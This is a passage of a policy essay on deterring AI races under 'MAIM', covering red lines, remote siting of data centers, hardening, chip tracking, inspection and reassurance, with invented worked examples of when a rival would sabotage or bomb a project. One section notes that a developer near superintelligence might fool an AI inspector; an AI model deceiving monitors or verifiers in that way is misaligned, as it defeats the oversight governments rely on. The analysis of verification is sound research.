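This was a friendly dispute between a company and reviewers it had invited. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would argue with far less evidence and far more suspicion.

A red line is possible even when progress is gradual. Uranium enrichment is gradual, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal capped it at 3.67 per cent. But enrichment has an agreed unit, and international inspectors measured it. Research automation has no agreed unit and no inspectors, so a developer can approach the line in steps so small that none seems worth a crisis, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

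### Clear lines and vague ones

A rival can obey a clear red line and still become more dangerous. In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran must not be allowed to finish producing enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium into another form. The line may well have limited the stockpile, but Iran kept installing centrifuges, which increased how quickly it could enrich uranium. An AI developer could likewise obey a ban on "fully" autonomous AI research by keeping one person on every research team, and lose very little speed.

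A clear red line can also trap the government that drew it. Barack Obama said in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would be a red line for him. A year later, a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give, and accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Critics said he had damaged the credibility of American threats, while defenders replied that Syria gave up most of its declared stockpile without a war. A president who had promised to bomb a Chinese data center could not count on a similar alternative to a strike.

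Governments sometimes stay vague to avoid both problems. *Refining MAIM* uses American policy on Taiwan as its example of deterrence, but that policy is vague mainly about what the United States would do. Everyone understands that the forbidden act is a large-scale attack on the island. In AI the forbidden act would also be unclear, so a state could cross the line without knowing it. Private companies do most of the research, and their engineers can hardly respect a limit that no government has stated.

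A clear early line with a mild response, combined with some vagueness about the later use of force, is probably more promising. The size of the measurement errors supports this. In an invented example, the line is a doubling of research speed, a project's true speed-up is 1.6 times, and a rival's estimates have a standard error of 0.4. Each estimate then has about a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 2. With four independent estimates a year, the rival would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

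The rival could avoid nearly all false alarms by reacting only to estimates above 2.8, but it would then miss a project that had really reached 2.4, well past the line at 2, about five times in six. If it first responds to a crossing by asking for an explanation, false alarms do little harm and it can keep the line at 2. A rival that starts with sabotage has to choose between attacking harmless projects and missing dangerous ones.

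## Placing data centers away from cities

If an attack on an AI project kills hundreds of people in a city, the victim's government can hardly treat it as a limited act. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to build large data centers in remote places. They call this city avoidance and take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers usually put missile silos and command posts far from large populations. But the US Air Force placed 18 Titan II missiles around Tucson, Arizona, where it already had a base.

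If an attack kills few civilians, the attacked country's government should face less pressure to retaliate. In surveys on cyberattacks, people favored harsher retaliation for more severe attacks, which lends this some support.

A data center doesn't need to be as far from a city as a missile silo. An enemy would attack silos with nuclear warheads, and the fallout could kill people hundreds of kilometres away. A conventional missile fired at a data center would destroy a building or two, so a few kilometres of open land would protect nearby residents from most misses and debris.

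### Where the largest sites are

Epoch AI estimates the power of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other records. The table shows the five largest in its data, all American, along with two Chinese sites and one in the Gulf. The figures cover the computing hardware but not the cooling. Distances are approximate and are measured to the city center.

| Site | Power in late 2026 | Distance from cities |
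|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | Inside Memphis, a city of about 600,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 20 km from South Bend |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | On the edge of Abilene, a city of about 130,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 25 km from Columbus |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 35 km from Atlanta |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 30 to 40 km from Hohhot |
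| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 MW | 40 km from Zhangjiakou, 200 km from Beijing |
| Stargate UAE | 200 MW expected in December | Near Abu Dhabi |

The power figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Zhangbei site's position comes from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data with coordinates. The forecast for the Emirati site is especially uncertain because the newest satellite image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) dates from November 2025, before the war with Iran. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* withholds the site's exact location because of the situation in the region.

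Of the five American sites, only Colossus 2 is well inside a large city. Most of the others are far enough out that a conventional strike would spare city residents, though few count as remote. According to the Modern War Institute, developers plan to build 67 per cent of new American facilities in rural areas because energy is cheaper there.

The two Chinese sites are far from the country's biggest cities, but they are also much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. China is building a state-led computing network, and Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that a vice premier inspected sites for it in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. The Chinese government could therefore probably impose a siting rule more easily than the US government, since American companies choose their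 own sites and local governments often decide whether they can build.

### What ties a data center to people

Electricity is the strongest constraint on where data centers can be built. A large site needs as much power as a city, and the quickest way to get it is often to build near existing power plants and transmission lines. The Abilene site uses both gas power generated on site and electricity from the grid, according to Epoch AI. A developer that builds its own power plant has more choice of location. The Modern War Institute describes a proposed campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station.

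Data centers also need fiber-optic cables and workers. A developer can extend a cable to a remote site, though this takes time and money. Construction needs thousands of people, but a finished site can run with a few hundred, so a strike on a remote site might kill more people during construction than after it opened.

Brookings notes that data centers answering users' queries benefit from being near those users, while training depends far less on location. Even for queries, the delay from distance often matters little, because a signal in fiber takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, while a chatbot may take several seconds to write its answer. Delay matters more for live speech or for soldiers using AI in combat.

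Training is also the work a rival would most want to stop, so the most threatening projects are among the easiest to move. But companies often use the same data center for training and for everyday services. Moving it away from a city would keep residents clear of an attack, but would not protect people who depend on those services from losing them.

### Whether remote sites are easier to bomb

The main objection to placing data centers away from cities is that a government may be more willing to order an attack that will kill few people. In the worked example of the exposure window, an attack was worthwhile for the rival when 24 × q exceeded c, where q was the probability it assigned to the project bringing dominance and c was its expected loss from attacking. For bombing, c was 20, so the rival had to be about 83 per cent sure that the project would bring dominance.

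Suppose 5 of those 20 come from civilian deaths, which bring harsher retaliation and international condemnation. If building in a remote place removes those 5, c falls to 15 and the rival needs to be only 63 per cent sure to attack. A rival that is 70 per cent sure would bomb a remote site but not the same project in a city.

The objection is sound, but remote siting could still reduce the risk of war. Suppose bombing a data center in a city has a 10 per cent chance of leading to general war, and bombing a remote one has a 5 per cent chance. Remote siting then lowers the risk unless it at least doubles the chance that someone bombs the site. It would also reduce deaths from the attacks themselves, unless they became much more common.

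Between the United States and China, c probably comes mostly from striking a nuclear power's territory at all, and only a little from civilian deaths near the site. If deaths account for only 1 of the 20, the rival still has to be 79 per cent sure after the data center is moved. Both the objection and the claim that remote siting would do much to prevent retaliation are then weak.

Supporters of MAIM could also welcome a lower c because it makes the threat of bombing more believable, though this helps only if the threat keeps the developer from starting. Leaving a project in a city to discourage attack would use the residents as a shield, which few governments would want to defend in public.

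### Power plants and shared sites

Moving a data center does little to protect a city that still shares its power plant, since an attack on the plant could cut off hospitals and water pumps far from the data center. A dedicated plant would largely avoid this if it were also remote. The turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), so they are still in the Memphis area.

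Putting data centers beside nuclear plants would bring a different danger, because a missile aimed at the data center could hit the plant by mistake. Amazon, for example, has a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and buys power from it.

Armed forces and civilians may also depend on the same data center. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon hosts Maven, an American military AI system, and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on a public cloud. In a war, an enemy would then have a reason to attack a data center even if it did not want to stop an AI project.

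### What the law of armed conflict allows

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the armed forces' current or intended use of the site. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian.

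A data center is a lawful target only if the data center itself serves the armed forces. It is not enough that the company has a contract with them or that developers once trained a military AI system there. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* adds that attacking a site because of its future use requires reliable evidence of what the enemy intends, and that an economic or political advantage does not count as a military one.

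This test makes a preventive strike on a civilian AI project hard to justify. The attacker would need evidence that the armed forces were using the site or would do so, and fear of what the project might make possible would not be enough. A government-run project intended to produce weapons would be a much clearer target. The attacker would also need a right to use force, which is a separate question under the UN Charter.

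If a site does serve the armed forces, lawyers disagree about how much its civilian users count. The United States and Israel treat the whole of a shared building as a military objective, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss and avoid it where feasible. Under both views, the attacker must consider harm to people in and around the building, so a strike on a remote site is easier to defend legally as well as politically.

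A power plant that supplies a military command post can be a lawful target even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. Nuclear power stations and dams have extra protection. The United States claims a right to attack objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort, though most states reject this. If other states adopted the American view, they could use it to justify attacks on American data centers.

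Lawyers disagree about the Gulf strikes too. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. According to Just Security, their legality depends on whether armed forces were using the sites, which nobody has established publicly. Iranian state media said the purpose of the strikes was to find out what the sites did, and attacking them for that purpose was unlawful even if armed forces were using them.

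Governments must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks on objects under their control. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), examines whether this requires them to separate civilian data centers from military ones. If a campus has several distinct buildings, only those in military use can become targets. Putting military work in its own buildings, or better still on its own campus, could therefore protect civilians more than moving a shared site away from cities.

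### Data centers in other countries

An American company that builds data centers abroad exposes the host country to attacks meant for the United States. Brookings warns that a host's promises cannot guarantee a data center's physical safety. It also says the United States might have to make new commitments to defend training clusters if they became concentrated abroad.

It is unclear who would retaliate for an attack on an American-linked data center abroad. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI infrastructure in other countries. At Stargate UAE, the chips probably belong to the Emirati company G42, and OpenAI will use them. A missile strike would therefore destroy Emirati property on Emirati territory, but it would also set back an American developer. Washington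 might treat the strike as an attack on its own AI industry, or it might leave the response to Abu Dhabi.

An attacker could hope to exploit this doubt by hitting an American project abroad. In the formula, c would fall, as it does with a remote site, but nearby residents might be no safer. The attacker could also misjudge Washington's response. That response would be somewhat easier to predict if the attack were in Norway or Japan, which the American Security Project lists among planned Stargate locations, because both countries have defence treaties with the United States.

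UNIDIR warns that attacks on data centers in neutral countries could widen a war. Rivals could also pressure a host country without attacking it. The Modern War Institute doubts that China would attack Malaysia, for example, but thinks China might press Malaysia to deny American companies access to data centers in Johor.

Brookings accepts some data centers abroad but wants governments to decide which kinds of work belong where. Running AI models for foreign users is a good reason to build near them. There is less reason to train models abroad, unless the United States cannot supply enough power at home. Local opposition makes that shortage more likely, and some American counties have already stopped approving new data centers.

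### Hardening, burial and the missile-defence comparison

A developer could also protect its data center instead of moving it. Hendrycks and colleagues think strong protection would make war more likely. Many strategists thought the same about missile defence before the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A country whose enemy had a good shield might build more missiles or fire early in a crisis. A well-protected data center could alarm rivals in the same way, because it would let a state race for superintelligence without fear of sabotage.

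Advocates of resilience think protecting data centers makes a rival less likely to attack, because the attack would probably fail. The American Security Project recommends backup capacity and data centers spread over long distances. Fully duplicating a data center would be extremely expensive because it would mean duplicating the AI chips too. Epoch estimated in August that the Colossus 2 data center had cost $35.8 billion to build.

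The worked example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a rival is 70 per cent sure that a remote project will bring dominance, though not within the next year. Bombing costs 15 and has a 60 per cent chance of working. The rival can attack now or spend the year finding out whether it is right:

- **No hardening.** Attacking now gains the rival 16.8 at a cost of 15, a net gain of 1.8. If it waits, there is a 70 per cent chance that it will confirm the danger and attack for a net gain of 9, which is worth 6.3 on average. It should wait.
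- **Hardening during the year.** If the work cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent, a later attack would gain at most 12 and never be worth its cost. The rival should attack now.
- **Hardening already complete.** An attack now would gain only 8.4, so the rival should not bomb.

Protection is most dangerous while a developer is adding it to a project that already frightens rivals, and much safer if the developer finishes adding it before anyone is alarmed.

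The result also depends on how much the rival stands to lose. In the third case, the rival still expects to lose 28 and has no useful way to attack the project. It might threaten something else that the leader values, and the leader would have less reason to stop. This is the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues fear. If the rival would lose only 10 from the leader's dominance instead of 40, bombing would never be worthwhile, and hardening would mainly protect the site from terrorists and smaller enemies.

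Governments might be able to agree to allow defences against drones but forbid building deep underground. The ABM Treaty was a similar compromise on missile defence. It let each side defend its capital and one missile field with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a protocol signed in 1974 reduced this to one site. Brookings doubts that even expensive defences would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones, so allowing these defences would do little to protect a project from a superpower.

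Developers may have to choose their level of protection early. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI warned in 2025 that they could end up with dozens of data centers they could not upgrade to the necessary security, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A government that later wanted much stronger protection might have to build new sites, and its rivals would probably see the construction from space.

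## Inspection and transparency

A government that cannot see what its rival's developers are doing may sabotage a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone. Inspection could make both mistakes less likely, but it could also show the inspecting government what to steal and where to strike.

### What a rival would need to see

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM depends on watching a rival's progress, which neither the United States nor China can do reliably. In his example of a false positive, American agencies see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is pulling ahead quickly. Washington sabotages the project and Beijing retaliates. In his example of a false negative, the agencies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone tries to stop it.

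Arnold expects a frightened superpower to think that missing a threat is worse than raising a false alarm. Its rival knows this and may strike first because it expects an attack.

Governments can monitor computing power by counting chips and photographing data centers. But Arnold thinks progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data, which are far harder to see from outside. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers spent considerably less and used much less infrastructure than their American competitors, and the result surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

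A site's computing power is more useful for ruling out a bid for dominance than for confirming one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that large-scale AI development still takes thousands of specialised chips, even after advances like DeepSeek's. A site with a few hundred chips is therefore unlikely to be a bid for dominance, while a site with 100,000 might be one or might be running AI for everyday uses such as homework help.

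Even with the right measures, agencies might be too slow to confirm a sudden breakthrough. They would also have many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American ones working on frontier models, and several more in Europe. Spying on them is also provocative, because a spy who can see how far a project has come can often copy the work. A developer that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

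Hendrycks and Khoja blame these problems on the race for superintelligence, not on MAIM. They argue that governments will not rush to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. Once the systems exist, governments could also use them to monitor earlier, safer red lines.

Bad intelligence about a rival does more harm when a government plans to act on it, even though rejecting MAIM would not improve that intelligence. A government that overestimates its rival may attack if it has plans for sabotage, whereas without them it would probably just spend more on its own AI. The reply is therefore convincing only if inspections begin before a serious alarm, because until they do, the threat of sabotage mostly encourages developers to hide their work.

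### How one inspection changes the decision

Suppose, as an invented example, that China thinks an American project is 10 per cent likely to have crossed an agreed red line. A warning sign then appears, such as the company's best researchers dropping out of public view. Signs like this appear in 90 per cent of forbidden projects and 20 per cent of innocent ones, so China's belief rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33

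China now inspects the project. The inspection has the same error rates as the warning sign and does not depend on the evidence behind it. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such projects, 100 of them forbidden.

| What China has seen | Forbidden projects | Innocent projects | Chance that the project is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning sign | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| A warning sign, then a clean inspection | 9 | 144 | 6% |
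| A warning sign, then an inspection that reports a violation | 81 | 36 | 69% |

In the worked example of the exposure window, covert sabotage was worthwhile once China's belief that a project was forbidden exceeded 0.25, and bombing once it exceeded 0.83. The warning sign alone therefore gives China reason to sabotage the project, but a clean inspection lowers the belief well below both thresholds. If China sabotaged every project that showed the sign, it would attack 180 innocent ones. If it sabotaged only those that also failed an inspection, it would attack 36 innocent ones, but nine more forbidden projects would escape.

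Inspection does not make a rival less suspicious on average, because some projects fail. A failed inspection raises China's belief that the project is dangerous to 69 per cent, which gives it more reason for sabotage but not enough for bombing. Another independent sign, equally reliable, would raise that belief to 91 per cent, and bombing would then be worthwhile too. Transparency protects harmless projects by exposing dangerous ones, so a state that intends to cross the line has good reason to keep inspectors out.

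Even if inspectors missed a forbidden project half the time, a clean result would still lower China's estimate of the chance that one exists to 24 per cent, just under the threshold for sabotage. But the inspection has to provide new evidence. If the warning sign was unusual electricity use and the inspectors only measured electricity use again, China would have no reason to change its mind.

Refusing inspection can also be evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding one. That presumption should be weaker the more an honest state would lose by agreeing. Suppose every forbidden project refused inspection after the warning sign, and half the innocent ones did so to protect their secrets. A refusal would then raise China's estimate of the chance that a project is forbidden from 33 to 50 per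 cent. If the inspection protected secrets so well that only a tenth of innocent projects refused, the estimate would rise to 83 per cent, about the point at which bombing becomes worthwhile.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to establish that the data centers they know about comply with the rules and that no others exist. According to Baker and colleagues, the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Perfect monitoring of declared sites would push a determined cheater towards building a secret one.

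*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a secret data center would have to be for others to miss it, based on what a satellite could see of its cooling equipment. The paper gives size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building |
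| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, as the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container |

A program that classifies satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from this one public analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But they also think a state that tried to conceal a site might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

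The largest American data centers use 60 to 120 times as much power as the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, so hiding one would be extremely hard. Smaller sites still matter because 10,000 H100s, running at typical efficiency for three months, could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the threshold in European Union law. The draft treaty from MIRI researchers would go much further and require monitoring groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, which are too small for satellites to detect.

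Governments can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need access to the airspace to use aircraft and records from electricity companies to monitor power use. Those records would help mainly with large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

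Declared chip inventories could narrow the search. Each state would report the chips it owned, and inspectors would compare the reports with sales records and visit the sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could equip a hundred hidden sites, each at the limit of what satellites reliably detect. Most of the missing chips probably belong to small owners with nothing to hide, but a rival could not be sure of that.

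New chips are much easier to follow, because few factories make them. Only three companies make the memory used with the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data center that installs it. The sooner an agreement started, the fewer untraced chips inspectors would have to look for.

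### Checking what the chips are doing

The most direct way to learn what a data center is running would be to get that information from its chips. A security feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could keep a record of the chip's work. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing the data to each other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot project for confidential safety tests.

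Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack the current versions. Another obstacle is that Beijing would have to trust security features designed by an American company, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's.

Devices outside the chips would avoid part of this problem, because the two governments could vet them together. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer could compare it with the work the developer had declared. Power meters and other sensors would show roughly how hard the chips were working. Inspectors could then rerun samples of the declared work and check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips had done.

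Engineers could fit many of these devices to existing chips, though the most thorough network taps would need redesigned hardware. A precise count might require a sensor on every chip, or millions in total, and some error would still remain. With a hypothetical 5 per cent margin of error, the owner of a million chips could divert 50,000 without anyone being sure.

In a July 2025 RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues concluded that either kind of technical monitoring would need substantial further development before it could withstand a determined state. They outlined plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but many of these had yet to be built or stress-tested.

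Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can expose violations without new technology. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, any of whom might reveal a violation. A state could respond by giving the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team. That would probably be easier in China, where, as Arnold notes, the law restricts domestic counterintelligence far less. Automation would help any cheater, because AI agents can replace people who might talk. An intelligence recursion, the project that rivals most want to detect, would need very few researchers and so would have very few potential whistleblowers.

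Inspectors could also work at the data centers permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, combines inspectors with tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices. It compares this to the IAEA, which increasingly supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would then check that they stay off.

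This is probably the most workable rule available now, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than determining what it is computing. But developers would have to keep chips off whenever the technology could not verify their use. A company that had spent $35 billion on a data center would object strongly to keeping it off until someone invented better sensors.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

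Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, which would examine a developer's code and commands on site and report only a verdict. The developer could erase the AI afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember any valuable algorithm they had seen. A pass or fail verdict contains one bit of information and a large model's weights contain trillions, so nobody could steal the model through the verdicts.

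Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to check plutonium from weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. The instruments took detailed measurements behind an "information barrier" and displayed only a green or red light. They worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put them into regular use. The host had to be sure that an instrument leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged it.

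An AI inspector would be even harder to trust, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and predict how it will judge every case. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that resist highly capable AI adversaries. A developer close to superintelligence would therefore have the best chance of fooling the inspector, at the time when its rivals would most need an accurate result.

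A verdict without supporting evidence would also make disputes hard to settle. If the AI reported a violation at an American site, Beijing would want to know what it had found, while Washington might blame a malfunction. Baker and colleagues recommend that states respond to ambiguous findings by first asking for an explanation, then investigating further and demanding closer inspection of the site. They would demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties only later. This would leave time to correct false alarms, which accounted for 36 of the 117 reported violations in the example.

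### What inspection gives away

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the state that allows it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement even when both want one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

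Iraq, for example, had reason to fear that weapons inspections would help its enemies attack it, although it had also concealed weapons from the inspectors. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes. The month before, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included security organisations that the inspectors had investigated.

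In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this trade-off to AGI, which they define as highly autonomous AI that can match or surpass people at most economically valuable work. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine it closely. It is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors checking an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it.

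Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because confidential computing and similar methods might let a developer prove facts about a model without disclosing it. If such methods become reliable, more kinds of agreement will be possible. A limit on computing power is easier to inspect than a limit on what a model can do, because inspectors mainly need to know how much work the chips have done, which reveals much less than testing the model. But such a limit is also less useful, since computing power is a weaker guide to danger than the model's abilities.

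Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, rather than try to control AI as such. It could, for example, require separate hardware or cryptographic marks. They recall that the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the rockets stood above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

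The cartel might help inspectors monitor AI-enabled weapons, but it would do little about an intelligence recursion, which a civilian company could run on civilian chips. Vaynman and Volpe assume that reaching AGI first would not bring a massive advantage. They accept that if it did, cheating might be too tempting for any agreement to work. Their proposal therefore suits a world in which states would have little need for MAIM.

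Inspection can also help an attacker. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations of data centers to choose military targets, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Satellites already show the largest data centers, so declaring them would reveal little. Details of the power, cooling and security inside would help an attacker much more.

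Suppose this knowledge raised an attack's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent. In the worked example, China would then need to be only 19 per cent sure of the danger to justify covert sabotage, and 63 per cent sure to justify bombing. If a project failed the inspection, China would be 69 per cent sure of the danger, so bombing would now be worthwhile. If the project passed, China would be only 6 per cent sure, and the project would still be safe. Even an attack that was certain to work would then gain China only about 2.4, less than the 6 it expected to lose by sabotage.

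A clean inspection may be out of date within months, but the floor plan that inspectors see stays useful for years. If the agreement broke down, China would lose the reassurance but keep information it could use to target the site.

Monitoring would also work best if states gathered their chips in a few places. In the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, each site's operator could cut the power to all its chips from a single point. Gathering chips would also make them easier to attack, and fear of attack is already leading the UAE to plan for spreading its chips out. A government that doubted its rival's good faith would probably refuse to gather its chips.

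Even a project that passes every inspection is at risk of theft, since a rival can benefit from a better algorithm whether or not the project is forbidden. Spies already look for such secrets and, unlike inspectors, aren't limited to agreed questions. Inspections that reported only a verdict would therefore add little to the risk, but they wouldn't remove it, since governments are unlikely to recall their spies just because they have inspectors.

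### Open Skies

Hendrycks and colleagues compare mutual observation of AI projects to the Open Skies Treaty. President Eisenhower proposed mutual surveillance flights to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Each member could fly unarmed aircraft over any part of another's territory at short notice. Officials from the host country flew on board, and all members could obtain the pictures. The rules limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which was fine enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to reveal much about how the tank worked.

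Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights, but the United States and Russia both withdrew. Washington accused Russia of illegally restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. It also said Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to help target infrastructure in the United States and Europe, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States left in November 2020. Russia worried that America's allies would still pass pictures of its territory to Washington, and left in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

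The treaty helped countries without good satellites more than it helped the United States and Russia, which could give up the flights and still watch each other from space. AI inspections might be harder to give up, because satellites cannot collect the information inspectors would get inside a data center. But inspections would also be much more intrusive than aerial photography, and governments would be tempted to end them as relations worsened, when a misjudgment would be most dangerous.

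A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah. They could examine some of what left each plant without learning everything that happened inside. The two governments had negotiated over nuclear arms for almost two decades before they agreed to these inspections. China joined neither treaty and has never had an arms control agreement with the United States that let each country inspect the other's military sites.

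## Reassurance and crisis communication

A government can learn from inspections what its rival is doing now, but not what the rival will want once its AI is stronger. Reassurance is meant to ease the fear about those future intentions. A crisis channel is for governments that are already alarmed and need to explain themselves to each other before they act.

### Why promises are cheap

On December 1, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He may well have meant it, but Chinese officials learn little from the statement because an American government that did want to strangle China would say the same thing.

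The political scientist Andrew Kydd examined this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his models, a state does not know whether its rival would return cooperation or exploit it. A trustworthy state can show that it is trustworthy by sending a "costly signal", a gesture that a state planning to exploit its rival would find too risky to make. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The withdrawal was such a signal because a leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

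Suppose a rival thinks it 40 per cent likely that the leading AI power is making a bid for dominance that will succeed. Suppose also that 90 per cent of harmless leaders would make a certain gesture, but only 15 per cent of those seeking dominance would. If the leader makes the gesture, the rival's estimate falls to 10 per cent, well below the 25 per cent that justified covert sabotage in the exposure-window example. If the leader refuses, the estimate rises to 85 per cent, just enough to justify bombing. A speech that every leader would make, harmless or not, leaves the estimate at 40 per cent.

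To reassure a rival, a gesture has to set back the plan that the rival fears. A state about to become dominant would gladly offer tariff cuts or farm purchases in exchange for a year of trust, since it could recover the money later. It would be much less willing to leave its chips idle or put its research under joint management, but those steps would also be a large sacrifice for a state that only wants to be safe.

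Part of the commitment problem is that a sincere government can be replaced by one with other aims. Gestures that are slow to reverse help somewhat. Gorbachev's successors would have needed years to rebuild the tank divisions he disbanded, whereas a company can end a pause in training within a day.

### How much trust restraint requires

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. It defines AGI as a discontinuous break with existing AI and assumes that exactly one country will build it. The country that builds AGI receives a value A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which covers disasters such as loss of control or a great-power war. A country that keeps the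 baseline pace while the other accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of building AGI first.

The table shows one country's expected payoffs for invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
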